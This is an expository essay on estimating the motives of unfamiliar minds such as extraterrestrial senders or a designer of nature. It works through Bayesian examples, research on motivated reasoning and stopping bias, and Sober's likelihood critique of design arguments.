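# Estimating the motives of unfamiliar minds without reasoning back from a desired conclusion

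## What it means to estimate the motives of an unknown mind

Estimating the motives of an unknown mind means assigning probabilities to its possible goals, with little or no experience of similar minds. People make such estimates about gods, extraterrestrials, animals and artificial systems, and they often care a good deal about the result. For example, if a radio telescope picked up an artificial signal from a nearby star, people would want to know whether the sender was friendly.

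Many people already have a view about aliens' motives. In YouGov's *Space and Aliens* (2026), a poll of 1,105 American adults, 41% thought it very or somewhat likely that aliens would come in peace if humans encountered them, 36% thought it likely that they would be hostile, and 39% were not sure on each item. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities that anyone assigned. People also connect motives only loosely with effects. Only 14% expected a visit to be good for human civilization, so at least a quarter of the sample thought peaceful visitors likely without expecting the visit to do any good. Answers also depend on the options offered. When Pew Research Center (2021) asked Americans for their best guess about UFOs, 17% chose friendly, 7% unfriendly and 74% neither. Most people chose the middle option when they had one, though the two polls do not contradict each other,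 since a question about UFOs differs somewhat from one about aliens.

No sender has ever been confirmed, so such an answer can't come from a record of past senders. It comes from a prior, the probability the estimator gives to each possible motive before taking the evidence in question into account. A few people state theirs. In *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, Caballero (2022) used the invasions of the last century, the military capabilities of the countries involved and the growth of energy consumption to extrapolate the probability that humanity would invade an inhabited planet once it could reach nearby stars. He then applied that figure to other civilizations. He estimated that the probability of being invaded by a civilization we message is two orders of magnitude lower than that of an impact by a planet-killing asteroid. The result depends on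 the strong assumption that other civilizations behave as humans do, but he states the assumption openly, so a critic can replace it.

Most priors are implicit. The psychologists Döbler and Carbon (2024) point out in *Inferring their minds and analysing our beliefs* that people who search for extraterrestrial signals already make implicit claims about alien minds and behaviour, even if the evidence they seek is objective. Someone who declines to guess what the sender of a signal wants, but then decides to reply or keep quiet, also makes an implicit claim, because the decision is reasonable only on some views of what the sender wants.

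### Minds, motives and dispositions

Here, a mind is whatever enables an agent to pursue outcomes, whether or not the agent is conscious. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, take a narrower view. They think it inappropriate to attribute intent to non-sentient species, because intent is presumably a property of sentience. The broader definition is useful because one can ask what an agent is pursuing without first settling what, if anything, it feels.

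A motive is what an agent is trying to bring about. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whatever the motive. Observers see only behaviour, and quite different motives can produce the same behaviour. For example, astronomers have listened for signals from other civilizations for decades and heard none. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on interstellar deterrence, sets out two explanations common among critics of the search: that civilizations are hostile and destroy one another on contact, or that they only believe this of each other and keep quiet out of fear. A third explanation, the "zoo hypothesis", is that they keep quiet to leave humanity undisturbed, as if in a wildlife preserve. The same tendency to stay silent could therefore come from fear or from consideration for others.

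Motives can also be final or instrumental. An agent has a final motive when it wants something for its own sake, and an instrumental motive when it wants something as a means. Baum and colleagues similarly distinguish intrinsic from instrumental value, and they observe that humans in conflict over land, resources or prestige often want these things as means to their own survival and flourishing. An estimator can infer fairly little about a final motive from an instrumental one. A sender that wants energy might want it for conquest, for the upkeep of a vast library, or for keeping as many creatures alive as possible.

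A benevolent-sounding final motive also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Baum and colleagues describe a "universalist" civilization, which gives equal weight to whatever it values wherever that thing occurs. Human lives would count if it valued life, but its impartiality would not benefit humans if it valued something they lack. "The sender" may also be a population with factions and mixed ethical views, as humanity is, so that no single motive describes it.

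### From priors to posteriors

The likelihood of a candidate motive is how probable the observed behaviour would be if the mind had that motive. The posterior is the probability that the mind has that motive, after the estimator has taken the behaviour into account.

Write M₁, M₂ and so on for the candidate motives, and E for the observation. If the candidates exclude one another and between them cover every possibility, then the probability of the observation is a weighted sum:

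P(E) = P(M₁) × P(E given M₁) + P(M₂) × P(E given M₂) + … + P(Mₙ) × P(E given Mₙ)

Each term is one candidate's prior times its likelihood. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior of any candidate as its own term divided by the whole sum:

P(Mᵢ given E) = P(Mᵢ) × P(E given Mᵢ) / P(E)

In the signal example, the sender might want to exchange knowledge (prior 0.5), protect itself against rivals (0.3) or find resources it can take (0.2). All the numbers here are invented. The decoded message contains detailed questions about Earth and almost no information about the sender. A sender that wanted an exchange would probably have offered more, so the likelihood of this message given that motive is only 0.1. A sender protecting itself might well write this way (0.4), and one looking for resources to take very probably would (0.8).

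| Candidate motive | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange knowledge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Protect itself | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Take resources | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.33 | 1 (before rounding) |

Before decoding the message, the estimator should have put the probability of one like it at about a third. After decoding, the candidate that was least probable at the start is the most probable.

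The 0.8 in that table is the probability of the message given a predatory sender, which is easy to confuse with the probability of a predatory sender given the message, 0.48. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only 8.2% of Americans in that age group died that year. People who conclude that a sender is hostile because a hostile sender would write exactly like this mistake a likelihood for a posterior.

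Now keep the message and the likelihoods fixed and change only the priors.

| Priors (exchange, protect, take) | Probability of the message | Posteriors (exchange, protect, take) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.44, 0.33, 0.22 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.15, 0.36, 0.48 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.04, 0.22, 0.74 |

All three estimators have moved in the same direction, but they still disagree badly. One puts the probability of a predatory sender at 0.22 and another at 0.74. The theorem's odds form shows how much evidence would bring them together. The odds between two candidates after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods. The message is eight times as probable under "take" as under "exchange", so the optimist's odds of "take" against "exchange" (top row) rise from 1:16 to 1:2, and the pessimist's (bottom row) rise from 5:2 to 20:1.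 A second message of equal strength, if it were independent of the first given the sender's motive, would bring the optimist to 4:1. After enough such messages, the starting point would matter little.

Listening doesn't help in two situations. The first is when an observation is equally probable under every candidate, because each posterior then equals its prior. Silence, for example, is about equally probable from the frightened civilization and the considerate one. The second is when a candidate has a prior of zero, which no observation can raise because zero times any likelihood is zero. An estimator who never thought of predatory senders, and split the probability between the other two in the original proportion, would end the example with 0.29 for exchange and 0.71 for self-protection.

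In ordinary science, the likelihoods are the firmer part of the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people with different priors can still agree on a likelihood if they know an objective probability or a frequency, or if the hypothesis logically entails the data. Scientists often design experiments to meet one of these conditions, so that any remaining disputes come from differences in unconditional probabilities. With an unknown sender, usually none of the three conditions holds. For example, we have no data on how resource-seeking civilizations word their messages.

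How likely an agent is to do something depends on what it can do as well as what it wants. Baum and colleagues expect any civilization capable of contact to be far more advanced than ours, and think humanity would almost certainly lose a fight. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues that even irrationally aggressive civilizations can probably be deterred. Two people who agree on the probability of a hostile motive could assign very different probabilities to an attack because of this disagreement alone.

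A likelihood can even determine the conclusion almost regardless of the prior. Döbler and Carbon discuss Michael Hart's 1975 argument that extraterrestrials do not exist. Hart reasoned that because humans colonize, at least one other species would have done so too, yet nobody has colonized the galaxy. In the terms above, he gave an uncolonized galaxy a likelihood close to zero if extraterrestrials exist. Döbler and Carbon object that such arguments treat what is possible as if it were probable.

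### Wrong estimates and biased ones

An estimate can be wrong without being biased. Someone who, on the best grounds available, gave a probability of 0.2 to the sender being predatory has made no mistake in reasoning if the sender turns out to be predatory, since things with a probability of 0.2 happen one time in five. An estimate is biased when something other than the evidence, such as a preference for one conclusion, has influenced it, even if the estimate happens to be right. Bias can affect the list of candidates, the priors, the likelihoods or the choice of evidence. Its effect on the choice of evidence is easy to overlook. The updating rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* requires updating on all of one's new evidence, so an estimator who updates on the sender's warm greeting and leaves out the probing questions gets a more comfortable posterior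 with no error in the arithmetic. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning.

It is seldom possible to tell from the number alone which kind of estimate it is. In YouGov's *Half of Americans believe aliens have visited Earth*, a poll from November 2025, 43% of those who thought aliens had never visited expected a visit to have a negative effect, against 22% of those who thought aliens had already come. The second group may have updated properly, because if visitors have been here and civilization has survived, that is some evidence against predatory ones. Or people who like the idea of aliens may believe more readily both that they came and that they are harmless. The poll fits both explanations, and telling them apart would require knowing whether these people would have reached the same estimate if they had wanted the opposite answer. Among specialists, Baum and colleagues complain that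 many discussions of contact assume one particular scenario, derived from the author's hopes and fears.

### Why unfamiliar minds are the hard case

An unfamiliar mind is an agent of a kind that the estimator has little or no experience of. Someone estimating its motives lacks most of what a physician has when reading a positive test result. The physician can apply Bayes' theorem using a prior from the disease's prevalence and likelihoods from earlier patients, and the course of the illness will soon show whether the diagnosis was right.

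The four kinds of unfamiliar mind that recur in the literature differ in how much evidence is missing. One is a designer of nature, which proponents of design arguments infer from the vertebrate eye or the laws of the cosmos. Elliott Sober has objected that nobody can say how probable the eye would be under design without independent grounds for ascribing goals to the designer. Extraterrestrials are so far hypothetical, and the main evidence about them is that nobody has observed any. Researchers can watch and test animals repeatedly, but animals cannot report what they want. Trained AI systems can give such reports, and their developers can rerun the same situation many times, but this kind of mind is new and its reports may echo the human writing it learned from.

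Feedback is also scarce. A message to a planet 50 light years away cannot bring a reply in less than a century, so the senders will not live to learn whether they misjudged the recipient. In Michaud and Cooper's dialogue *SETI* (2011), Michael Michaud says that without confirmed information about the nature or behaviour of extraterrestrial intelligence, speculation about contact rests on things like belief and preference.

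The stakes are often very large. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) opens with a 2016 dispute between Buchanan and Vakoch in *Nature Physics* over whether sending messages to extraterrestrials puts humanity's existence at risk. Some researchers have considered a moratorium. In a Cato Unbound debate (2014), Robin Hanson ran a cost-benefit analysis of very loud radar signals and found that even a small probability of a hostile listener makes them not worth the risk. For example, if a hostile listener would do a thousand times as much harm as a friendly one would do good, sending is a bad bet at any probability of hostility above roughly one in a thousand.

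This argument is about what to do and doesn't change the probability of hostility, but it does change how high or low each side needs the estimate to be. Opponents of transmission need only argue that the probability is above a very low threshold, while supporters have to argue that it is below one in a thousand. Because there are no past senders to count, there is little evidence to rule out either argument.

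## How a wished-for conclusion shapes the estimate

Neither side in the dispute over sending messages to the stars can simply pick the probability of hostility it prefers, because people can seldom believe something just because they want to. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, built her account around that limit. She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Someone with a directional goal searches memory for beliefs and rules that would support the preferred answer, and accepts it only if the resulting case seems good enough to convince a dispassionate observer. The person feels objective throughout and doesn't notice that the opposite wish would have brought different beliefs to mind.

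On this account, people need material to build a case for the conclusion they want. Kunda points to an experiment by Omoto and Borgida, in which white men who expected to date a white woman rated her no more favourably than men who expected only a brief meeting. Earlier experiments had found that people do warm to someone they expect to date. She suggests that Omoto and Borgida's participants knew too little about the woman (her tastes in food, colours and so on) to build a favourable case. People estimating the motives of an unfamiliar mind also have little direct evidence, but they can draw on many analogies, since human history alone has enough traders, missionaries and conquerors to support almost any view of a stranger's intentions.

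### Which motives come to mind

Wishes can affect an estimate before anyone has assigned a probability, because they affect what people think of. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some people to value introversion and others to value extraversion, then asked them for memories of their own behaviour. The first group recalled more introverted behaviour and tended to recall it first. The effect had limits, though. In a similar experiment, extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had learned to value.

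Recalling one's own past is quite different from listing a stranger's possible motives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, describes a closer case from biology in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, on the site Read the Sequences. Natural selection isn't a mind, but predicting its results poses a similar problem because it favours some outcomes over others by a standard unrelated to human preferences.

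Before about 1966, some biologists believed that predators would restrain their breeding because overpopulating their habitat and exhausting their prey would harm the group. But within any group, individuals that breed freely leave more offspring than individuals that hold back, so the genes for free breeding spread. Restraint could evolve only if selection between groups were strong enough to outweigh this, and Yudkowsky considers the necessary conditions nearly impossible. Michael J. Wade later created such conditions in the laboratory, using *Tribolium* flour beetles. In Yudkowsky's account, the adults adapted by eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae.

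To explain why nobody had predicted this, Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine belonging to a tribe that will soon run short of food. Someone might propose that each couple stop at one child, but nobody would propose that everyone have as many children as possible and then hunt and eat each other's, starting with the girls. He describes the brain as a search process that goes straight to options its owner would prefer and never generates most of the others. This is efficient for making one's own plans but a poor way to predict natural selection. He argues that the cannibal strategy is the obvious one for natural selection, and that the two strategies are about equally simple as mutations.

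Yudkowsky adds a second stage, in which people learn that evolution doesn't work the way they do but rarely give up their prediction. Instead, they look for a new, evolutionary reason to expect the same result, for example that foxes which restrain their breeding will end up with more descendants. Kunda describes much the same process in her account of how people construct justifications. Yudkowsky also suggests that this tendency evolved because our ancestors did better if they could argue sincerely that other people's goals required doing things their way.

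It's less clear that a wish was responsible. A mistake in theory would also explain the prediction of restraint. Even someone with no wish for restraint would expect animals to do what benefits the group if they overestimated the strength of selection between groups. But that mistake doesn't explain why cannibalism was missing from the list. If what matters is keeping numbers down, eating the young serves the group as well as breeding less does, so a biologist who applied the theory impartially should have considered both. Something else narrowed the search, perhaps a preference for the gentler outcome. Or the biologists may just have imagined what people would do, which is projection and requires no wish. The two explanations are hard to separate here because the humane solution is both the one people would prefer and the one they would think of first.

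Yudkowsky gives no evidence about what the biologists hoped for. He describes the beetle experiment in one sentence, without the number of populations, the rate of cannibalism or a comparison with beetles under ordinary conditions. The case is therefore a good example of a missing candidate, but much weaker evidence that optimism caused the omission. The omission affects the estimate whatever its cause, because an unlisted candidate effectively has a prior of zero.

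### How much weight each motive gets

After someone lists the candidate motives, a preference can raise or lower the probability they give each one. Marks tested this effect of preference in 1951 by asking children to predict whether they would draw a picture card from a mixed pack. More of them expected a picture when it earned a point than when it lost one, even though they knew the proportion of pictures in each pack and took it into account.

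Kunda cautions that most of these experiments did not measure probability estimates directly, so the wish may have changed only what people took a given probability to mean. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance can call it "slightly likely" or "somewhat likely". In an experiment by Arrowood and Ross, people in different conditions gave different answers on a six-point verbal scale about their own chances of having to take a test, but their percentage estimates for people in their situation were the same. The only study in Kunda's review that found an effect on probability estimates, by Irwin and Snodgrass, was also the only one in which people had to work out the frequencies from a series of observations instead of being given them. People estimating alien motives aren't given the frequency of hostile civilizations either, so their estimates are more vulnerable to their wishes.

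Preferences also affect judgments of what other people are like, which is closer to estimating motives. Berscheid and colleagues showed participants a taped discussion among three people, one of whom the participant expected to date. Participants liked the expected date more than the other two, rated that person's traits more positively and felt surer of their ratings. They also paid more attention to the expected date and remembered more about them. Kunda interprets this as participants having both kinds of goal at once. They wanted to know what their date was like, so they paid closer attention, but they also wanted the date to be nice, so the extra attention did not remove the bias.

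### How the evidence is read

People can draw different conclusions from the same observation by changing their background beliefs about what it means. Klein and Kunda told participants that they would play a history trivia game with a man, either as his partner or as his opponent, and then showed them a sample of his performance, in which he answered every question correctly. Future partners rated him as better at history than future opponents did. Future opponents still rated him above average, but compared with future partners, they thought that the average student was better at the task and that luck played a larger part in it.

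In Bayesian terms, these participants had raised their estimate of the probability that a man of ordinary ability would get a perfect score. The observation hadn't changed, but their conclusion now seemed to follow reasonably from it. Someone who wants a sender to be friendly can do the same. If the message contains probing questions about Earth, that person can decide that curious civilizations normally open a conversation with questions, which makes the message much weaker evidence of a predator. Few people would object, because nobody knows how curious civilizations behave on first contact.

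People also hold unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Participants raised reasonable objections, such as small samples and missing controls, but were more critical of whichever study contradicted them. By the end, the two groups' attitudes had moved further apart. Kunda notes, however, that participants on both sides moved towards the conclusion of the first study they saw before the experimenters gave them any criticisms of it. People seem to accept unwelcome evidence when they have no means of refuting it.

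### When the search stops

An estimator who reads each piece of evidence fairly can still go wrong by stopping when the evidence suits them. Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied this in 1992 with a test for a supposed enzyme deficiency. Decision Science News, in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's description of the study. Participants put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. Ditto and Lopez told some that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so everyone saw the same result. People for whom that result was bad news watched the strip for longer before accepting it.

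Repeating a test only when its result is unwelcome makes a false welcome conclusion more likely. Suppose the unwelcome answer is true, and each run of a test has a 30% chance of wrongly giving the welcome one. Someone who repeats the test until it gives the welcome answer, up to a limit of two tries, avoids the false conclusion only if both results are unwelcome. The probability of that is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the person reaches the false conclusion 51% of the time. With up to three tries the probability of error is 66%, and with up to *n* tries it is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

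Suppose also that the test gives the welcome answer 70% of the time when that answer is true. The table shows how strong the evidence from such a conclusion is under two descriptions of what happened. Each figure is how many times more probable the description is if the welcome answer is true than if it is false.

| Maximum tries | False welcome conclusion | "There was a welcome result" | Full record, if only the last try was welcome |
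|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 51% | 1.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 66% | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.2 | 0.08 |

A person who stops at the third try and remembers only the final result will think the evidence favours the welcome answer by 2.3 to 1. The full record, with two unwelcome results and one welcome one, favours the unwelcome answer by the same margin. Retesting is harmless if the person counts every result, but here the person has treated the unwelcome results as failed attempts.

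These figures assume the tries are independent. Rereading a sender's message with the same assumptions would mostly repeat the first mistake, so the error rate would stay closer to 30%. Consulting one expert after another until somebody finds the message friendly fits the calculation better, at least if the experts don't all make the same assumptions.

### Wishes and honest differences in priors

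Many of these results can also be explained without wishful thinking. In studies before Ditto and Lopez's, people who tested positive for a fictitious enzyme deficiency judged the test less accurate, and the deficiency less serious, than people who tested negative. Kunda points out that students tend to assume they are healthier than average, and someone who is probably healthy has good reason to doubt a positive result. Likewise, a participant in the paper-strip experiment who expected to be healthy, and for whom green meant healthy, expected the strip to turn green, so it made sense to give it more time.

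Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, make this kind of objection to two standard experimental designs. In one, researchers describe the same methods as reaching a politically welcome conclusion for some participants and an unwelcome one for others. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or an unfriendly political source. Assigning participants at random doesn't solve the problem, because changing the conclusion or the source changes other things besides what people are motivated to believe, particularly how well the information fits with what they already think.

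Honest priors alone can lead two people to judge the same report very differently. Suppose both read an expert's report that a sender is peaceful, which one of them thought 90% likely beforehand and the other 10% likely. Both give the expert an even chance of being reliable, and both assume that a reliable expert is always right and an unreliable one does no better than a coin toss. By Bayes' theorem, the first person should now put the probability that the expert is reliable at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or 64%, and the second at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25), or 17%. The person whose prior view fits the report trusts the expert more, though neither person wished for a particular conclusion.

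Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, ruled out this explanation by fitting each message to the person who received it. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on nine politicized topics, including crime, refugees, climate change and racial discrimination. For each question, they gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then got a message saying the true answer was above or below that number. The message came at random from one of two sources, one always right and the other always wrong, and participants judged how likely it was to be from the truthful one.

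Because participants had just declared the two directions equally likely, neither message should have told them anything about its source. Everyone's prior is in effect 0.5, which in the example of the expert would leave the probability of reliability at exactly 50% whatever the report concluded. Thaler's model adds one term to Bayes' theorem in its logarithmic form:

log odds of the truthful source after the message = log odds before + log likelihood ratio + φ × (difference in motive)

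The difference in motive is how much more attractive the person finds the message being true than false, and φ is how susceptible the person is to such attractions. A Bayesian has a φ of zero. The experiment makes the likelihood ratio 1, so its logarithm is zero and any systematic change must come from the last term.

Participants thought messages favouring their party's position were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages against it. The effect was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics was between these two levels. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and a preregistered plan, and the main results held.

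If the two averages behind the 9-point difference lie evenly on either side of 50%, at 54.5% and 45.5%, then a welcome message has the same effect as an imaginary piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. This is small compared with the sender's message in the earlier example, which was eight times as probable under one motive as under another. But the bias could act on every observation, and ten ambiguous observations, each with the same slight push, would multiply the odds by about six. Thaler's experiment did not test whether the bias accumulates like this.

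The design also has a drawback. Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that real information seldom comes as a claim that the truth is above or below one's own best guess. They relied on a different property of Bayesian updating, that the order in which people learn things should not affect what they finally believe. If a wish distorts how people read evidence, the distortion should be greater when they already have the wish as they read.

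In their first experiment, Little and Nunnari told participants which party tended to support a real ballot proposition, either before or after giving other information about it. Endorsements strongly influenced how people said they would vote, but no more so when they came first, so there was no sign that partisan loyalty distorted how people read the other information. In the second experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after seeing the information, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start. About half of the increase between the two groups seems to come from how participants updated as each piece of information arrived, although that analysis was not preregistered.

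A fair amount of the evidence survives the objection. Kunda's experiments with dates and trivia partners randomly assigned people to want a particular answer but gave them no information bearing on it, so honest priors can't easily explain the difference. Thaler's design rules out that explanation, and the result on arguing is hard to explain if people were simply updating their beliefs. But the objection does defeat the inference that anyone who distrusts unwelcome evidence must be reasoning from a wish. *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (2025) concludes that earlier work does not justify calling partisan motivated reasoning pervasive or inevitable.

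All of this evidence concerns health, politics and other people, so applying it to gods or extraterrestrials is an extrapolation. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026), a study of how people judge news on politicized topics, found more motivated reasoning on complex topics than on simple ones, and on some topics greater cognitive ability made it stronger. This suggests that the bias may be worse for unfamiliar minds, because their motives are among the most complex topics.

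### Wishing for bad news

People can have many reasons to prefer a grim conclusion. That preference still counts as motivation under Kunda's definition, which includes any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning.

Thaler expected his participants to want several answers that were bad news about the world. He assumed that Republicans would want to hear that crime got worse under Obama and that refugees increased violent crime, and that Democrats would want to hear that upward mobility is low and racial discrimination severe. The overall effect is consistent with people trusting bad news more when it supports their side, but doesn't prove it, because the effect on each topic combines both parties. On crime, for example, it could come mainly from Democrats who trusted the good news.

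Little and Nunnari's second experiment suggests how arguing for a cause could make someone more alarmed. Participants had no prior stake in the side they argued for, yet having to argue for it was enough to shift their views. Someone who campaigns against sending messages to the stars needs hostile aliens to be a serious possibility, and reads each new argument knowing which side it helps. A campaigner in favour has the same problem in the other direction. The stopping calculation also applies to both fear and hope. Given the same error rate, a person who keeps consulting experts until one is alarmed will reach a false alarm as often as the hopeful person reaches false comfort.

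Pessimism can also appeal to people because it seems to reflect well on them. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, suggest that people are more likely to reason towards a conclusion the more central it is to their idea of themselves, though they consider it an open question whether all motivated reasoning works this way. If so, someone who prides themselves on being hard-headed has a reason to want the harsher estimate, and may dismiss a benevolent motive as naive before considering how well it explains the evidence. Yudkowsky describes optimism as ranking the possibilities by one's own preferences and then predicting one that ranks high. The same procedure produces pessimism when the preference is for sounding unsentimental rather than for a happy outcome. The experiments described here did not test this kind of motive, so we can only guess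 how common it is.

Such pessimism counts the stakes twice, though it is easily mistaken for caution. The case for silence already rests on the scale of the possible harm, so it needs only a small probability of hostility. Someone who raises their estimate to one in three because the stakes are so high is counting that harm in both the probability and the decision. High stakes also don't guarantee more careful thought. Kunda suspected that when people already want a particular answer, the prospect of serious consequences from a mistake may make them work harder to justify that answer, though nobody had seriously tested the idea at the time.

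## Choosing motives to fit what has already been concluded

Even someone with no stake in the answer can choose motives to fit a conclusion. A person who is already sure that an agent did something can assume the agent wanted to do exactly that, and then count the fit between motive and deed as evidence that the agent did it. Philosophers have studied this mistake most closely in the argument that an intelligent designer made living things.

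William Paley gave the best-known version of the design argument in 1802. Someone who finds a watch on a heath will conclude that it had a maker, because its parts fit together for a purpose. Paley thought there was "precisely the same proof" that the eye was made for vision as there was that the telescope was made to assist it. Many readers take this as an argument from analogy, in which eyes resemble watches, watches have makers, and so eyes probably have one too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* instead classes it as essentially deductive. On that reading, unguided nature cannot produce certain kinds of order, and the eye has one of them, so it must come from a mind. Identifying that mind as God is a separate step on either reading.

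Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, reconstructs the design argument as a comparison of likelihoods. The eye would be extremely improbable if chance had produced it and much more probable if a designer had, so it is evidence for design over chance.

Comparisons like this often work. Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey, was supposed to draw lots for the top place on the ballot, and Democrats got it 40 times out of 41. Fair draws would favour Democrats that heavily about once in 50 billion such series, whereas a clerk cheating for his party could easily produce the result. The inference that he cheated is good because we know, without looking at the draws, that party officials want their party to win and that a clerk can cheat.

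### Sober's reply

Sober thinks the argument about the eye lacks that kind of knowledge. His reasoning has four premises:

1. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first.
2. "A designer made the eye" gives the eye no particular probability until someone specifies what the designer wanted and was able to do.
3. The evidence for those goals and abilities must be independent of the eye and of the assumption that a designer made it.
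4. Nobody has such evidence about a designer of living things.

If the premises are true, nobody can say whether the eye favours design over a rival hypothesis. Sober doesn't claim that the eye would be improbable under design, or that no designer exists.

The premise about likelihoods follows from the odds form of Bayes' theorem. The need for goals and abilities is clearest in Sober's formula, which is the same kind of weighted sum as the one for the sender's message, with each combination of a goal and an ability as one candidate. Write D for "a designer made the eye", O for the eye's observed features, and GA₁, GA₂ and so on for the goal-ability pairs:

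P(O given D) = P(O given D and GA₁) × P(GA₁ given D) + P(O given D and GA₂) × P(GA₂ given D) + …

The second factor in each term is the weight, meaning how probable it is that a designer would have that goal and that ability.

The probability of the vertebrate eye differs across three possible designers (all numbers here are invented). The first wants exactly this eye and can make it, so the probability is 1. The second wants animals to see but would accept any of several designs, so the probability is 0.1. The third wants animals to see but can't work with living tissue, so the probability is 0. A rival hypothesis gives the eye a probability of 0.2.

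| Weights (exactly this eye, any working eye, unable) | Probability of the eye under design | Ratio to the rival's 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.37 | 1.8 |
| 0.01, 0.09, 0.9 | 0.019 | 0.1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The eye and each designer's probability of making it are the same in every row. Only the weights differ, and they are a choice even in the second row, where they are equal. Changing them takes the evidence from favouring design by 5 to 1 to ruling it out. Someone who puts a weight of *w* on the first designer and the rest on the last gets a likelihood of exactly *w*, so a free choice of weights can produce any likelihood from 0 to 1.

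A Bayesian can use their own opinions about designers to fill in the weights and get a likelihood, but a person with different opinions has no reason to accept it. The physician in the earlier example could defend the likelihoods in a diagnosis by pointing to previous patients, but there are no previous designers of eyes to point to.

### Why the goals can't come from the eye

If we weight a designer's possible motives by looking at the eye, we will favor the motives that make the eye likely. The eye focuses light very well, so its designer presumably wanted it to. A designer who wanted that and could do it would certainly have made an eye like this one, so the likelihood comes out at 1.

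Sober answers with a parody. Suppose someone proposes that electricity made the eye. They reason that, since we know what the eye is like, electricity must have been bound to make it that way if it made it at all, so the eye has a probability of 1 under the electricity hypothesis. Nobody would accept this as evidence for electricity, although it has the same form as the argument about the designer. If we allowed both arguments, the two hypotheses would have equal likelihoods, and the eye would not be evidence for one over the other. The same reasoning could give any observation a probability of 1 under any proposed cause.

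It is harder to say exactly which assumptions an estimator may use. Lutz (2025), in *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics*, shows that if any assumption is allowed, every theory is testable, because one can always assume that if the theory is true, it will rain in the Sahara in exactly one year. Requiring each assumption to be well confirmed isn't enough. Because the earth is not a cube, "If the theory is true, the earth is not a cube" is well confirmed for any theory. Lutz therefore requires an "honest" set of assumptions, which contains only confirmed assumptions and includes everything their confirmation depends on. In this example, the set must include the fact that the earth is not a cube, and the prediction follows from that fact without the theory.

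The same requirement blocks the argument from the eye. The claim "the designer wanted this eye" rests on the eye's existence, so a set of assumptions stated honestly must include the eye's existence if it includes that claim. Those assumptions already make the eye's existence certain, so adding a designer cannot make it more probable.

Lutz applies this to Intelligent Design, the modern form of the argument, whose proponents do not specify the designer. He argues that for any designer with a given probability of having some intention, one can consistently describe another with a different probability of having it. The theory therefore does not raise the probability of any observation. An observation raises the probability of a theory exactly when the theory raises the probability of the observation, so no observation can support Intelligent Design. Lutz also notes that Sober lists proponents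 who say nobody can know the designer's intentions, which amounts to conceding the fourth premise.

Specifying the designer makes the theory testable but exposes it to refutation. Young-earth creationists hold that the biblical God made the universe only a few thousand years ago. Under standard physics, light from stars many thousands of light years away could not have reached us yet, but we see it. Some creationists reply that God created the light already on its way. Lutz concludes that they have saved creationism from refutation by giving up standard physics, and have thereby made it untestable.

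### The same test for the critics

Critics of design also often assume they know what a designer would want. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made a famous argument from the panda's thumb, an enlarged wrist bone that the animal uses to strip leaves from bamboo. Gould considered it workable but clumsy. He thought a sensible designer would have done better, whereas evolution could only modify the bones that the panda's ancestors already had.

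Sober objects that Gould had no independent evidence that a designer would want pandas to have efficient thumbs. A designer with that goal and unlimited ability would probably not have made the thumb pandas have. But a designer who wanted related species to share a body plan might well have made it, and so might one who didn't much care how fast pandas eat. A creationist can't answer Gould by simply assuming one of these other designers, because that would be choosing a goal to fit the thumb, just as Paley's followers choose one to fit the eye.

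Part of Gould's argument still holds. Descent with modification leads us to expect structures like the thumb, whatever we believe about designers. But Gould has not shown that the thumb would be improbable under design, which he needs for the comparison. His argument also works against an opponent who has already said what the designer wants. Someone who cites the eye as evidence for a designer who wants efficient organs has to assume the same designer for the thumb. If the eye's features are quite probable given that designer (0.9, say) and the thumb's are quite improbable (0.05), the calculation has to include both probabilities.

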